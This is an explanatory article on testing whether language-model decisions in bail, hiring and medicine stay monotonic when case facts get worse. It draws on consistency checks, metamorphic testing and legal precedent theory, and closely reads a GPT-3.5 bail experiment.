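# Language-model decisions that become more favourable when the facts get worse

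## What it means for a decision to move the wrong way

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing. A user can then describe a case and ask for a decision, which the model gives in its reply. Researchers have tested such models on decisions in bail, hiring, lending, medicine and law. In some of these tests, a model refused a request and then granted it after the researchers made the facts of the same case worse.

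In an invented example of a decision moving the wrong way, a 27-year-old man is under arrest for shoplifting, a misdemeanour, and has two prior convictions. A model receives these facts and must answer YES or NO to whether he should get bail (release from custody until trial). It answers NO. When someone changes the number of prior convictions to three and leaves the age, the charge and the wording the same, the model answers YES.

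Anyone who agrees that three convictions are worse than two can see that something has gone wrong, without knowing whether this man ought to get bail. That judgement is part of a partial order, a ranking that orders some pairs of cases by which is worse and leaves other pairs unranked. For example, a man with three convictions and a misdemeanour charge is unranked against a man with one conviction and a felony charge, so the test does not apply to that pair. The edited description is a counterfactual variant, a copy of a case in which one or two facts change and the rest stay the same. Building variants this way limits the comparison to pairs whose ranking people can agree on.

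Monotonicity means that making a case worse never makes the decision more favourable, and making it better never makes the decision less favourable. A violation is called a reversal. If the record gets worse, a change from NO to YES is a reversal, but a change from YES to NO or an unchanged answer is not. Some experiments also allow the answer "undecided", which ranks between YES and NO. A strict reversal is a reversal from one definite answer to the other, so moves to or from "undecided" are excluded.

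### Why a reversal proves an error

The general rule behind the example comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, who wanted a way to find mistakes in answers that no human can mark. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, the true answers to them must stand in a relation Q. Then a model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

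P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

People have to be able to check P and Q, but they don't have to know any of the true answers. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the chance of surviving it must be at least 50%. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, whatever Argentina goes on to do.

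In the bail case, P is "the second case is the first with a worse record", and Q is "the right answer to the second case is no more favourable than the right answer to the first". (Fluri and colleagues ran this check on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and did find reversals.) With two possible answers to each of two cases, there are four combinations that might be the truth. Q rules out one of them, NO followed by YES, and that is the combination the model returned. Three remain:

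| Right answer, two convictions | Right answer, three convictions | The model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| NO | NO | the approval |
| YES | YES | the refusal |
| YES | NO | both answers |

Every row contains at least one mistake, so the reversal proves that the model got at least one decision wrong, but it doesn't show which row applies. The model might keep a man in jail who should be released, or release one who should stay in jail, and finding out which requires knowledge from outside the test.

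The argument assumes that the facts are ranked correctly, though people do dispute which facts make a case worse. It also assumes that each case has a right answer, which Fluri and colleagues take to exist even where nobody knows it. A reader who doubts that bail cases have right answers can rely on a weaker assumption, that a fixed standard should never count a worse record in a defendant's favour. No such standard, however harsh or lenient, gives NO for two convictions and YES for three. The model's two answers are therefore indefensible together, even if reasonable people would defend either one alone.

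Passing the test shows much less about a model than failing it does. A program that prints NO for every defendant never produces a reversal, and neither does one that prints YES for every defendant, or one that refuses bail only from the ninetieth conviction on. All three pass, but they cannot all be right, because they give conflicting answers for nearly every defendant. Passing also doesn't prove that a model is consistent, since a tester can try only a finite number of pairs and the untried ones may contain a reversal. Fluri and colleagues point out that consistency over all inputs is hard to prove for most properties, whereas one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

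### Monotonicity in symbols

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give the definitions in a form that fits any model whose input is a list of features. Such a model is a function

M : X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y

where Xᵢ holds the possible values of feature i and Y holds the possible decisions. Each of these sets has an order, ≤. For bail it is convenient to let "higher" mean "better for the defendant" throughout, so that two convictions rank above three, a misdemeanour above a felony, and YES above NO.

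The single-feature form concerns one feature i. M is weakly monotone in i if, for any two cases x and x′,

(xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i) ⟹ M(x) ≤ M(x′)

Strong monotonicity drops the requirement that the other features stay equal. For bail, this would lead to the absurd result that a murder suspect with no record must fare at least as well as a shoplifter with one old conviction. Sharma and Wehrheim note that "monotonicity" in the literature mostly refers to the weak version, and the invented bail case needs only that version.

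The group form covers a set of features F. M is weakly group monotone in F if

(xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i in F and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j outside F) ⟹ M(x) ≤ M(x′)

The condition on the left uses a partial order. If one feature in F improves while another gets worse, the condition fails in both directions, and the definition imposes no constraint. There is also a strong group version, in which the features outside F can vary freely.

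For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the weak group form follows from the single-feature form, because a reversal when two facts get worse implies a reversal when only one does. Suppose a tester makes both the charge and the record worse, and the answer moves from NO to YES. If the model also answers YES when only the charge is worse, then changing the charge alone caused a reversal; if it answers NO, then the reversal came from making the record worse as well.

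Checking either form takes two runs of the model. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, call such requirements 2-safety properties. In their loan example, a bank that refuses an applicant should still refuse if the applicant's income falls. By contrast, a tester needs only one run to check the rule that a bank should refuse anyone with no income.

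### Invariance, accuracy and non-monotonic logic

Invariance requires that a decision stay the same when the only change is one that ought not to matter. Rewording the shoplifter's file is such a change, and so is altering his race, which is why some tests of fairness are invariance tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) writes invariance as an equality and monotonicity as an inequality. If two questions P and Q are paraphrases, a forecaster F must satisfy F(P) = F(Q). If P only implies Q, it must satisfy F(P) ≤ F(Q). *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a test kit for language software that makes the same distinction. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its invariance tests, which check that the prediction stays the same, and its directional expectation tests, which check that it changes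 in a certain way. Monotonicity is the weaker requirement. Any change of answer after a paraphrase is a fault, but after an added conviction only a change in the defendant's favour is, so a model that ignores convictions altogether still passes.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires knowing the right answers, which are scarce for bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues observe that if a suspect is in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that even when the right answers are known, accuracy on examples held back from training often overstates how well a model performs.

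A toy example from Sharma and Wehrheim shows that a model can contain a reversal even when it fits its data perfectly and the data contain none. In their five past loan decisions, a higher income or a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan, and a small decision tree reproduces all five correctly. They then give the tree two new applicants, each with an income of 30,000 dollars and no children. The tree assigns a "high" loan to the applicant with a contract length of 9 and a "medium" loan to the one with a contract length of 10.

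Inconsistency is a reason to distrust a forecaster, but correcting it does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared a range of language-model forecasters and found that the more consistent ones tended to forecast better. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some consistency checks but was weak for others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they satisfied chosen checks. It improved on those checks but not on the ones they had held back, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

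Logicians use "monotonic" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines Monotony as the property that if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from any larger set Σ ∪ Σ′. Deductive logic has this property, but everyday reasoning does not. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they rightly withdraw the inference when told that Tweety is a penguin, so "non-monotonic" is not a criticism in this sense.

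A decision can violate one of these properties and satisfy the other. A judge who means to grant bail, learns of a conviction and refuses has withdrawn a conclusion on new information, which Monotony forbids. The decision is still monotonic in the sense that matters for bail, because the worse record led to the less favourable outcome. The logic of withdrawn conclusions also does not excuse a decision that becomes more favourable when the facts get worse. It could do so only if the new fact were a reason for release, but then the fact would not have made the case worse, and the relation P would not have held. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) applies the word more loosely to text in general, where clarifying or restrictive information is expected not to make a model's output regress. The paper notes that current models frequently violate this expectation.

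### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from a prompt that contains the instructions and the case file, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The bail decision is the YES or NO generated as the answer. Many recent models first generate reasoning in the same way, and the answer then depends on that text too. Nothing in this procedure requires a fixed threshold, such as a number of convictions above which the answer is NO. The model processes a file with two convictions separately from a file with three, and no step compares the results. Any consistency between the two answers comes from the model's training.

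Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next token. At 0 it picks the most probable token, and higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Suppose a model is asked for a one-word answer and gives NO a probability of 60% and YES 40%. At temperature 0 it should answer NO every time. At temperature 1, where the software draws tokens at exactly the probabilities the model computed, it answers YES in about four runs in ten. The approval probability is the share of favourable answers over repeated runs. For a model whose answers vary, monotonicity can then mean that the approval probability must not rise when a case gets worse.

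A single pair of answers can move the wrong way by chance. Suppose a third conviction lowers the probability of approval from 40% to 30%, which is the right direction. One run on each file will still produce NO for the better record and YES for the worse one 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). One of those two answers is wrong even if the reversal happened by chance, but the pair doesn't show that the model tends to favour the worse record. To show that, a tester needs to run each file repeatedly. Christakis and colleagues handled chance this way in a simulated moon-landing game, playing ten rounds from a starting position and ten from an easier one, then comparing the wins.

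Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues report that the answers from OpenAI's models still varied somewhat at that setting, and several newer models do not allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default.

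### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs have a required relation to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for ordinary software, where testers often lack an oracle, a means of telling whether an output is correct. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking its answer directly is hardly feasible. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can run the program again with the ends swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault. The name reflects the way new test cases evolve from old ones. Chen and colleagues compare the method with Manuel Blum's earlier work on program checkers. Like the bail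 test, a checker can accept a wrong output, although any output it rejects is certainly wrong.

The practical advantage, which Terragni (2026) stresses in *From Untestable to Testable*, is that a tester can write a relation once and apply it to any number of automatically generated inputs without anyone labelling the answers. Christakis and colleagues built software that does this for criminal records. It draws a defendant from a dataset, adds between one and ten felonies, compares the risk ratings that the model under test gives before and after, and logs a bug if the rating falls.

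Language models are harder to test this way than the route-finder because language is ambiguous. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work on language software and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them on three models. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the input text. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, but when the team examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Many of the rest came from ambiguity. For instance, a supposed paraphrase had changed the meaning, so the expected relation between the inputs did not hold and the test was invalid. Changing "two prior convictions" to "three" is much less likely to cause this problem than rewriting a sentence, though it still relies on the judgement that the third conviction makes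 the case worse.

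## When an added fact really makes a case worse

Few people would dispute that three convictions are worse than two, but other edits are harder to rank. Another symptom may make a doctor less worried, and a court may apply a different rule to a graver charge. Anyone who calls a reversal an error must argue that a sound decision-maker never treats a worse case more favourably, and must have grounds to believe that the added fact made this case worse. Decision theory and law both provide arguments for the first claim, and most objections concern the second.

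### The argument from dominance

Decision theorists break a choice down into acts, states and consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook who can crack an extra egg into an omelette. Cracking the egg is an act, the possible states are that the egg is fresh or rotten, and the consequence is a larger omelette or a ruined one. One act state-wise dominates another if it is better in every possible state, which makes it the better choice however likely each state is.

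Dominance can rank options even when the usual rule of decision theory cannot. That rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of its consequences weighted by their probabilities. In the Pasadena game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n dollars if that happens on flip n, so gains alternate with losses. Adding the probability-weighted payoffs in different orders can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game has none either, but it pays a dollar more on every outcome, and it seems plainly better.

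Applied to two men, the model's bail decisions would keep the man with two convictions in jail and release the man with three. Swapping the decisions would still jail one man and release one. Suppose that jail would harm both men equally, and that the chance of a new offence after release is 35% for the man with three convictions and 30% for the other. The swap would then lower the risk to the public without adding to the harm from jail, so people should prefer it whether they care mostly about liberty or about safety.

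This is stochastic dominance, meaning the better policy is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome or higher. It is not state-wise dominance, because in some states the man with two convictions would reoffend and the man with three would not. The argument therefore depends on the third conviction not lowering the risk. For some facts, the argument needs no such premise. If two job applicants differ only in that one also speaks Spanish, and the job uses Spanish, hiring the Spanish speaker gives the employer that skill in every state.

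### A fortiori reasoning and precedent

Lawyers use an argument called *a fortiori* ("from the stronger"), which needs no probabilities. If a court had enough reason to keep one man in jail, it has at least as much reason to jail another man whose case is worse in some respect and better in none. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal account of when an earlier decision binds a later court. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* describes Horty's account and its origin in HYPO and CATO, two computer programs that generated arguments about the misuse of trade secrets in US law.

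CATO describes a case by its factors, which are typical fact patterns that each favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reproduces the catalogue. Thirteen factors favour the plaintiff, such as that the defendant obtained the information by deception. Another 13 favour the defendant, such as that the defendant worked the information out by taking the product apart. The programs produced the kind of debate good lawyers might have, without naming a winner. Horty wanted to know when earlier cases leave a court no choice.

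The same method works for an invented bail case. Suppose that a court released a defendant who had a job and a family home, despite a prior conviction and a felony charge. Three more defendants then come before it:

| Defendant | Factors for release | Factors against release | Must the court release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case | job, family home | conviction, felony charge | (released) |
| Ana | job, family home, perfect attendance at past hearings | conviction | yes |
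| Ben | job, family home | conviction, felony charge, missed hearing | no |
| Carl | job | conviction | no |

Under what Horty called the result model, the rule is as follows. If the earlier case had the set R of factors for release and the set A against, and ended in release, then a court must release a new defendant with factors R′ and A′ whenever

R ⊆ R′ and A′ ⊆ A

An earlier decision to release a defendant obliges the court to release a new one only if the new defendant has all the earlier one's good factors and no additional bad ones. Ana meets both conditions. Ben has an extra bad factor and Carl lacks a good one, so in both cases the court can distinguish the precedent, which means pointing to a difference that weakens the new case. The court may still release Ben and Carl, but it is not required to.

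For a decision to keep someone in jail, the two conditions swap, so the court must also jail any later defendant who has all the same bad factors and no additional good ones. This rule is a legal form of monotonicity. When a tester adds a bad factor to a file, R stays the same and A grows. If a model answered NO to the original file and that answer is treated as a precedent, a YES to the worse file contradicts it.

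*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows how such a contradiction spreads to later cases. In its example, one plaintiff wins, and another loses despite having more factors in their favour and fewer against them. One precedent then requires a third case to go to the plaintiff, and the other requires it to go to the defendant.

Horty's reason model makes precedents bind more widely by taking account of the reason the court gave. Suppose the court in the earlier case had explained that the job alone outweighed both the conviction and the felony charge. Carl has a job and only the conviction against him, so the court must now release him too. The court can still decide Ben's case either way, because the earlier decision didn't weigh a missed hearing. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as building a shared priority ordering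 on reasons in this way, one case at a time.

HYPO treated facts that can take many values, such as the number of convictions, as dimensions. Prakken points out that in practice it is often hard to say whether a given value favours one side, and proposes a model that requires only knowing which direction of change does. For bail, this means that people can agree that three convictions are worse than two without deciding whether two are a lot. Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* (2020) that adding dimensions unexpectedly made the reason model equivalent to the result model, so that it supported only a fortiori reasoning, and he proposes a change to restore the difference. This problem did not cast doubt on a fortiori reasoning itself, which is all that a test for reversals uses.

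The legal argument has limits, because courts can overrule earlier decisions and some legal systems give precedent less force. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, notes that in civil-law countries, where statutes are the main source of law, precedents mostly persuade rather than bind. Neither limit justifies a model's conflicting answers when it gives them minutes apart under the same instructions, since they don't come from different judges or follow a change in the law. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, by Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, applies the theory of precedent to machine learning by treating a system's training data as a body of decided cases.

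Language models do not seem to handle past cases as this theory requires. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models requests to decide under written rules, along with similar past cases, some without their outcomes. A case without an outcome is not a precedent, yet all six Claude and GPT models in the study approved less often when the facts of these cases called for approval than when they called for denial.

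### Four ways the ranking can fail

Each CATO factor favours the same side in every case where it appears. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work like this. He defends holism, the view that the same fact can count for something in one case, count against it in a second and have no bearing on it in a third. Donnan (2008) gives Dancy's definition of the opposite view, atomism, which holds that a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason for the same side in every case.

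The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates holism with the colour of an object. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who believes they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The red appearance then gives them no reason at all to believe "red", rather than a reason that is outweighed. Reasons for action can also reverse. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against the law in question.

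In hiring, for example, this could produce a justified reversal. A clinic wants someone to run support groups for people with addictions, and an applicant has volunteered in such groups for five years. A tester adds that the applicant was addicted to alcohol and has been sober for ten years. For most jobs, an employer who gave this fact any weight would count it against the applicant. Here it makes the volunteering more valuable, because the applicant now knows the groups both as a volunteer and as someone who has been addicted. The clinic could reasonably reject the original applicant and hire the altered one.

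Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples involve only non-ultimate reasons. In the clinic case, this would mean that past addiction matters only through its bearing on how well the applicant would do the job, a more basic reason that always counts in the same direction. Crisp adds that it is hard to see how some reasons could vary, such as the fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, defenders of principles can also reply by spelling out the exceptions. They can answer the apparent counterexample of killing in self-defence by saying that the right principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence".

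A tester can do something similar by choosing files in which no known exception applies. Holism shows that testers have to compare whole files because they cannot give a fact the same rank in every case. It does not show that a decision-maker may reward a worse case.

**A bad fact can undercut another bad fact.** Suppose a defendant's file lists a missed court hearing, which suggests that he may not return for trial. A tester adds an arrest for shoplifting in another county. An extra arrest normally makes a case worse, but the dates show that he was in a cell there on the day of the hearing. A judge who mainly fears that he will abscond may now release him. The edit has added both an arrest that counts against him and an explanation that counts for him. With both counted, the partial order doesn't rank the two files, so no pair of answers to them counts as a reversal.

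Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, formalise a related effect, which they call blocking. In their version of CATO, factors support broader legal concerns either strongly or weakly, and a factor's weak support for a concern no longer counts if an opposing factor supports the same concern strongly. They tested six models from 2025 on 253 pairs of cases per task. When the models judged whether a lawyer could emphasise or play down a single difference between two cases, accuracy ranged from 65% to 92%. When they had to find all such differences, it fell to between 11% and 34%. The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra factor made an answer wrong, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a reversal reflects a subtle reading of how the facts interact.

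**Disclosure can signal candour.** A defendant tells the officer who interviews him before the bail hearing about a conviction in another state that the court's records had missed. This makes his record worse, but volunteering damaging information is also some evidence that he will keep a promise to come back. A court might give his honesty more weight than an old conviction. His honesty can help him only if the file shows, or lets the reader guess, that the information came from him.

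**A graver charge can bring in a different rule.** Suppose a county runs a supervised treatment programme as an alternative to jail, and the law limits it to people facing felony charges. A man with a drug addiction and a misdemeanour charge stays in jail because he has nowhere stable to live. If the charge were a felony, he would qualify for the programme, and the judge could release him into it. A judge who follows the law exactly will then produce the pattern NO, YES without making a mistake, though one can fault the legislators who wrote the rule. Araszkiewicz explains that in civil-law reasoning, cases are grouped by the statutory conditions that apply to them. On that view, a new charge can move a defendant into a different group, where the decision in the old case no longer shows what the new decision should be.

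### Decisions and predictions

An added crime might not raise the true risk of reoffending, even if it interacts with nothing else in the file. Fluri and colleagues adapted their bail prompt from earlier studies that asked people or language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. They asked instead whether the defendant should get bail. They reasoned that approving bail because someone had committed more crimes is "definitely unfair and illogical", whereas the effect of more crimes on the actual probability of reoffending is less clear. They thought it unlikely, but possible, that beyond some number of crimes, one more would lower that probability.

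The change helps because an accurate prediction has to match the facts, while a decision applies a standard that people choose. Suppose that among 27-year-old men on shoplifting charges, 40% of those with two convictions reoffend and 38% of those with three. An accurate forecaster must then give the men with three convictions the lower risk. But people can still choose a standard for decisions under which a longer record never helps a defendant.

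Real data may contain such dips, though the evidence is often hard to interpret. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, used census data to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They compared a model that could never lower its prediction as education rose with one whose training only discouraged such drops. They took the low correlation between education and income, 0.33, as a sign that income may not always rise with education, and concluded that the stricter model sometimes missed real signals. But a correlation of 0.33 could also come from a steady rise with wide variation between individuals. The stricter model also ranked people slightly more accurately on these data, scoring 0.917 against 0.908 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

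The change of question leaves open whether the decision should depend on anything except the prediction. Judges deciding on bail commonly ask whether the defendant will return for trial and whether other people will be safe in the meantime, and both questions call for forecasts. If a judge released everyone whose risk was below 39% and jailed everyone else, then on the invented figures above the judge would jail the man with two convictions and release the man with three, and both decisions would be right by that standard.

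The pair is an error only if the criminal record matters for some reason other than risk. The most natural reason is that nobody should be released because they committed another crime. Many people will accept this as fair, and it also avoids giving anyone an incentive to offend. Others will object that the defendant has already served the sentences for those convictions, and that bail is not a punishment. Fluri and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they also ran the version that asks about reoffending. It contained similar inconsistencies, assuming the true risk rises with the number and severity of past crimes.

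Testers can also check whether a dip in risk could plausibly explain a model's decision. A real dip would occur at roughly the same number of convictions for similar defendants, and it would change a decision only if the cut-off fell between the risks before and after the added conviction. Reversals at two convictions for one man, five for another and nine for a third, all with similar files, do not fit that pattern.

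Some software gives both a forecast and a recommendation, which testers can examine separately. COMPAS, a widely used program for predicting reoffending, produces risk scores and also recommends a level of supervision. In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues tested each for consistency with the a fortiori principle. Inconsistent supervision levels are easier to criticise than inconsistent risk scores, because the people who set the levels could have made them consistent whatever the true risks are.

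### Four edits put to the test

Most objections to treating an added fact as worse don't apply to one more prior conviction if the file gives only a total. A total contains no details that could explain a missed hearing, and it doesn't suggest that the defendant volunteered anything. But if the file also records that he has never missed a hearing, a third conviction implies that he attended more hearings, and a judge who cared only about whether he would return could count that in his favour. If the standard also gives weight to the criminal record itself, or the file leaves attendance out, ranking three convictions as worse than two is about as safe as a ranking can be.

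Changing a misdemeanour to a felony is less safe, because the class of a crime is a poor guide to how dangerous a defendant is. A judge may worry less about a man charged with a felony for forging cheques than about one charged with a misdemeanour for hitting his wife. Fluri and colleagues give the example of replacing a murder charge with one of small theft. Murder is clearly worse, but the wider the gap between two charges, the more likely they are to fall under different bail rules. The best test pairs are two charges of the same kind, such as a smaller and a larger theft, that fall under the same rule.

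An added symptom often does not make a case worse, because it can be evidence against a dangerous or treatable cause. Doctors regard a cough as evidence against a streptococcal throat infection, for example, because coughs usually come with viruses. If a model recommends a throat swab for a patient with a sore throat and a fever, but not when the patient also has a cough, it has made no mistake. A tester who assumed that more symptoms always call for more care would wrongly count this as a reversal. Adding that the patient is struggling to breathe, however, makes the case more urgent whatever the cause, so the model should not recommend waiting longer.

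Removing a qualification from a description can leave it unclear whether the person lacks it. CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took security measures and a separate one, favouring the defendant, for a plaintiff who took none, and a case may contain neither. Prakken reports Horty's suggestion that one should decide factor by factor whether to read a missing factor as its opposite. If a tester deletes a nursing licence from a résumé, a reader may assume that the applicant has no licence, or that every applicant for such a job has one and this one didn't bother to list it, so it is safer to state that the applicant has none. Removing a qualification may also fail to make the case worse. An employer with a three-month filing job to fill may prefer an applicant without a law degree, expecting that a lawyer would soon leave. A tester can be sure that losing a qualification makes the case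 worse only if the job calls for it and having it brings no drawback.

### When a reversal is an error

A reversal between two files proves that at least one decision is wrong if all of these conditions hold:

1. The standard for the decision counts the added fact against the person, and the file contains nothing that would turn it into a point in their favour.
2. The added fact does not explain away or weaken any other bad fact in the file.
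3. The fact comes from a source that reveals nothing about the person's honesty, such as a court register.
4. The same rule applies to both versions, and the same options are open to the decision-maker.
5. The standard gives the fact weight apart from any forecast, or there is good evidence that the risk in question does not fall when the fact is added.

If one of these conditions fails, or if informed people disagree about whether it holds, the reversal is only a reason to look closer. The tester can then name the fact that might justify the reversal, remove it from both files and run the pair again. Suppose a model approves bail only when a third conviction is added, and someone suggests it was rewarding the defendant's candour. The tester can state in both files that all convictions come from the court's own records. If the reversal remains, candour cannot justify it. If it disappears,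 the model may have been responding to candour, but a change of wording can also alter an answer for no good reason, so one rerun isn't enough to tell.

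## Bail decisions that improved when the criminal record got worse

The files in the 2023 bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues meet most of these conditions, because they give past crimes only as totals. The team made the records of 1,560 real defendants better or worse and checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions moved the wrong way. At temperature 0, they did so for 78 defendants, or 5%. In most of those cases one of the two answers was "undecided", and the model gave opposite definite answers for only ten defendants.

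### The COMPAS data

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, collected the defendants' records to look for bias in the risk-prediction program COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The records cover each defendant's demographics, reason for arrest, and number and type of past crimes.

Many researchers have since used these records to compare ways of predicting reoffending. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found COMPAS to be no more accurate or fair than a linear model with two features, and that it did about as well as laypeople. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weight for past crimes is positive, one more crime can't lower the predicted risk. A model can therefore avoid reversals and still predict as well as COMPAS did. Researchers also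 use the data to test monotone models, which are built so that the output can't move the wrong way when chosen inputs change. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version with 13 features and treats four of them as monotone.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains that right answers are scarce for bail, so researchers can compare automated predictions only with human judges' decisions. It also reports that more than two-thirds of the people in US jails are awaiting trial and legally presumed innocent.

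### What the model had to decide

For each defendant, Fluri and colleagues made five variants with a less severe record and five with a more severe one, or 15,600 variants in all. To make a variant, they picked one or two of these attributes at random and changed them in the same direction:

- the charge, which they switched between a felony and a misdemeanour
- the number of prior crimes
- the number of juvenile misdemeanour charges
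- the number of juvenile felony charges

The team did not change sex or age. They describe their changes as slight, which fits adding or removing an offence better than it fits their example of replacing a murder charge with one of petty theft.

The prompt gave the model the role of an expert legal assistant to a judge, with instructions to reason only from the information provided, consider several factors before deciding, and put YES or NO on the last line. Five short sentences then gave the defendant's sex and age, the charge, its class, the number of prior convictions and the juvenile charges, but not the defendant's race. The final question was whether this person should be released on bail. The description of the defendant followed the wording Dressel and Farid used when they asked people to predict reoffending, but the instruction to reason first was new.

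Although the prompt demanded YES or NO, the model sometimes left the decision to the judge or came to no conclusion. The team recorded such replies as UNDECIDED. They ran the experiment at temperatures 0 and 0.5. One description of the set-up mentions GPT-4 as well, but the results cover only GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Temperature | Suspects with an inconsistency | Share of 1,560 suspects | YES to NO | NO to YES |
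|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 5.00% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1.35% | 1 | 1 |

### What the 5% includes

A suspect counts as inconsistent if the answer to any one of the ten variants moves the wrong way from the answer to the original file. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a suspect who is refused bail, where a YES or an UNDECIDED for any worse record is a violation. The same rule applied to the other possible answers gives the full list:

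| Answer to the original file | Violation if a worse record gets | Violation if a better record gets |
|---|---|---|
| NO | UNDECIDED or YES | (impossible) |
| UNDECIDED | YES | NO |
| YES | (impossible) | UNDECIDED or NO |

The last two columns of the results table count the strict reversals, which Fluri and colleagues call blatant violations. There were ten at temperature 0 (0.6% of suspects) and two at temperature 0.5 (0.1%). The other 68 inconsistent suspects at temperature 0, and the other 19 at 0.5, were counted because of an "undecided" answer.

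Cases in which the model leaves the decision to the judge are weaker evidence of a mistake. If it refuses bail to a man with two convictions but defers to the judge on a man with three, it has treated the worse record more leniently without granting bail. It may have just failed to follow the instruction to answer YES or NO.

In all ten pairs, the model approved bail for the worse record and refused it for the better one. The seven moves from YES to NO count as violations because the model approved bail for the real defendant and refused it for a copy with fewer or lesser crimes. In the three moves from NO to YES, it refused bail for the real defendant and approved it for a copy with a worse record.

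In the main text, Fluri and colleagues describe the 5% as cases in which the model had denied bail and changed its decision when it saw an objectively worse record. The appendix shows that this cannot be true of all 78 cases. At least seven began with an approval, so the description fits 71 at most, and only three of those are known to have ended in an approval. A reader who took the main text to mean that a worse record would have moved 5% of suspects from refusal to release would overestimate the known number by a factor of 26.

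The figure also depends on how many variants the team tried, because it counts suspects with at least one violation among their ten variants. If each of the 78 suspects had only one, violations would make up 0.5% of the 15,600 variants, and the share would be higher if some had more. Also, when the original answer is NO, the five variants with better records cannot produce a violation, because no answer is less favourable than NO.

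Comparing every variant only with the original also misses some reversals. Suppose the model refuses bail to a man with three convictions, grants it when his record is changed to two, and refuses it when his record is changed to one. Neither variant does worse than the original, so the case is not counted, even though the model treated him more favourably with two convictions than with one.

The table does not separate the four attributes either. If the ten strict reversals all came from added or removed convictions, they would be strong evidence of error. If they came mostly from changed charges, someone would have to read the pairs and check whether a different bail rule could justify the answers.

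Fluri and colleagues also do not say, in the paper or in their blog post about it, how many times they ran the model for each bail answer. In their forecasting tests, they ran each experiment several times and used the median, and in the post they describe this as their general practice with OpenAI's models. The number of runs matters because the ten strict reversals in 15,600 comparisons (one in 1,560) are few enough that occasional random changes of answer could account for all of them. It might also help explain why the model was more consistent at the higher temperature, where one would expect more random changes.

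### A low rate and an absolute standard

Fluri and colleagues expected more violations than they found, given the other tasks in the paper, and they attribute the low number to the simplicity of the files. They suggest that a model can easily learn simple rules when it has so few features to consider, and that such rules are mostly consistent, though not necessarily legally correct.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo gave nearly every suspect the same answer, which would have left it few opportunities to contradict itself, whatever rules it had learned. The results table does not rule this out because it does not give the share of suspects who got bail.

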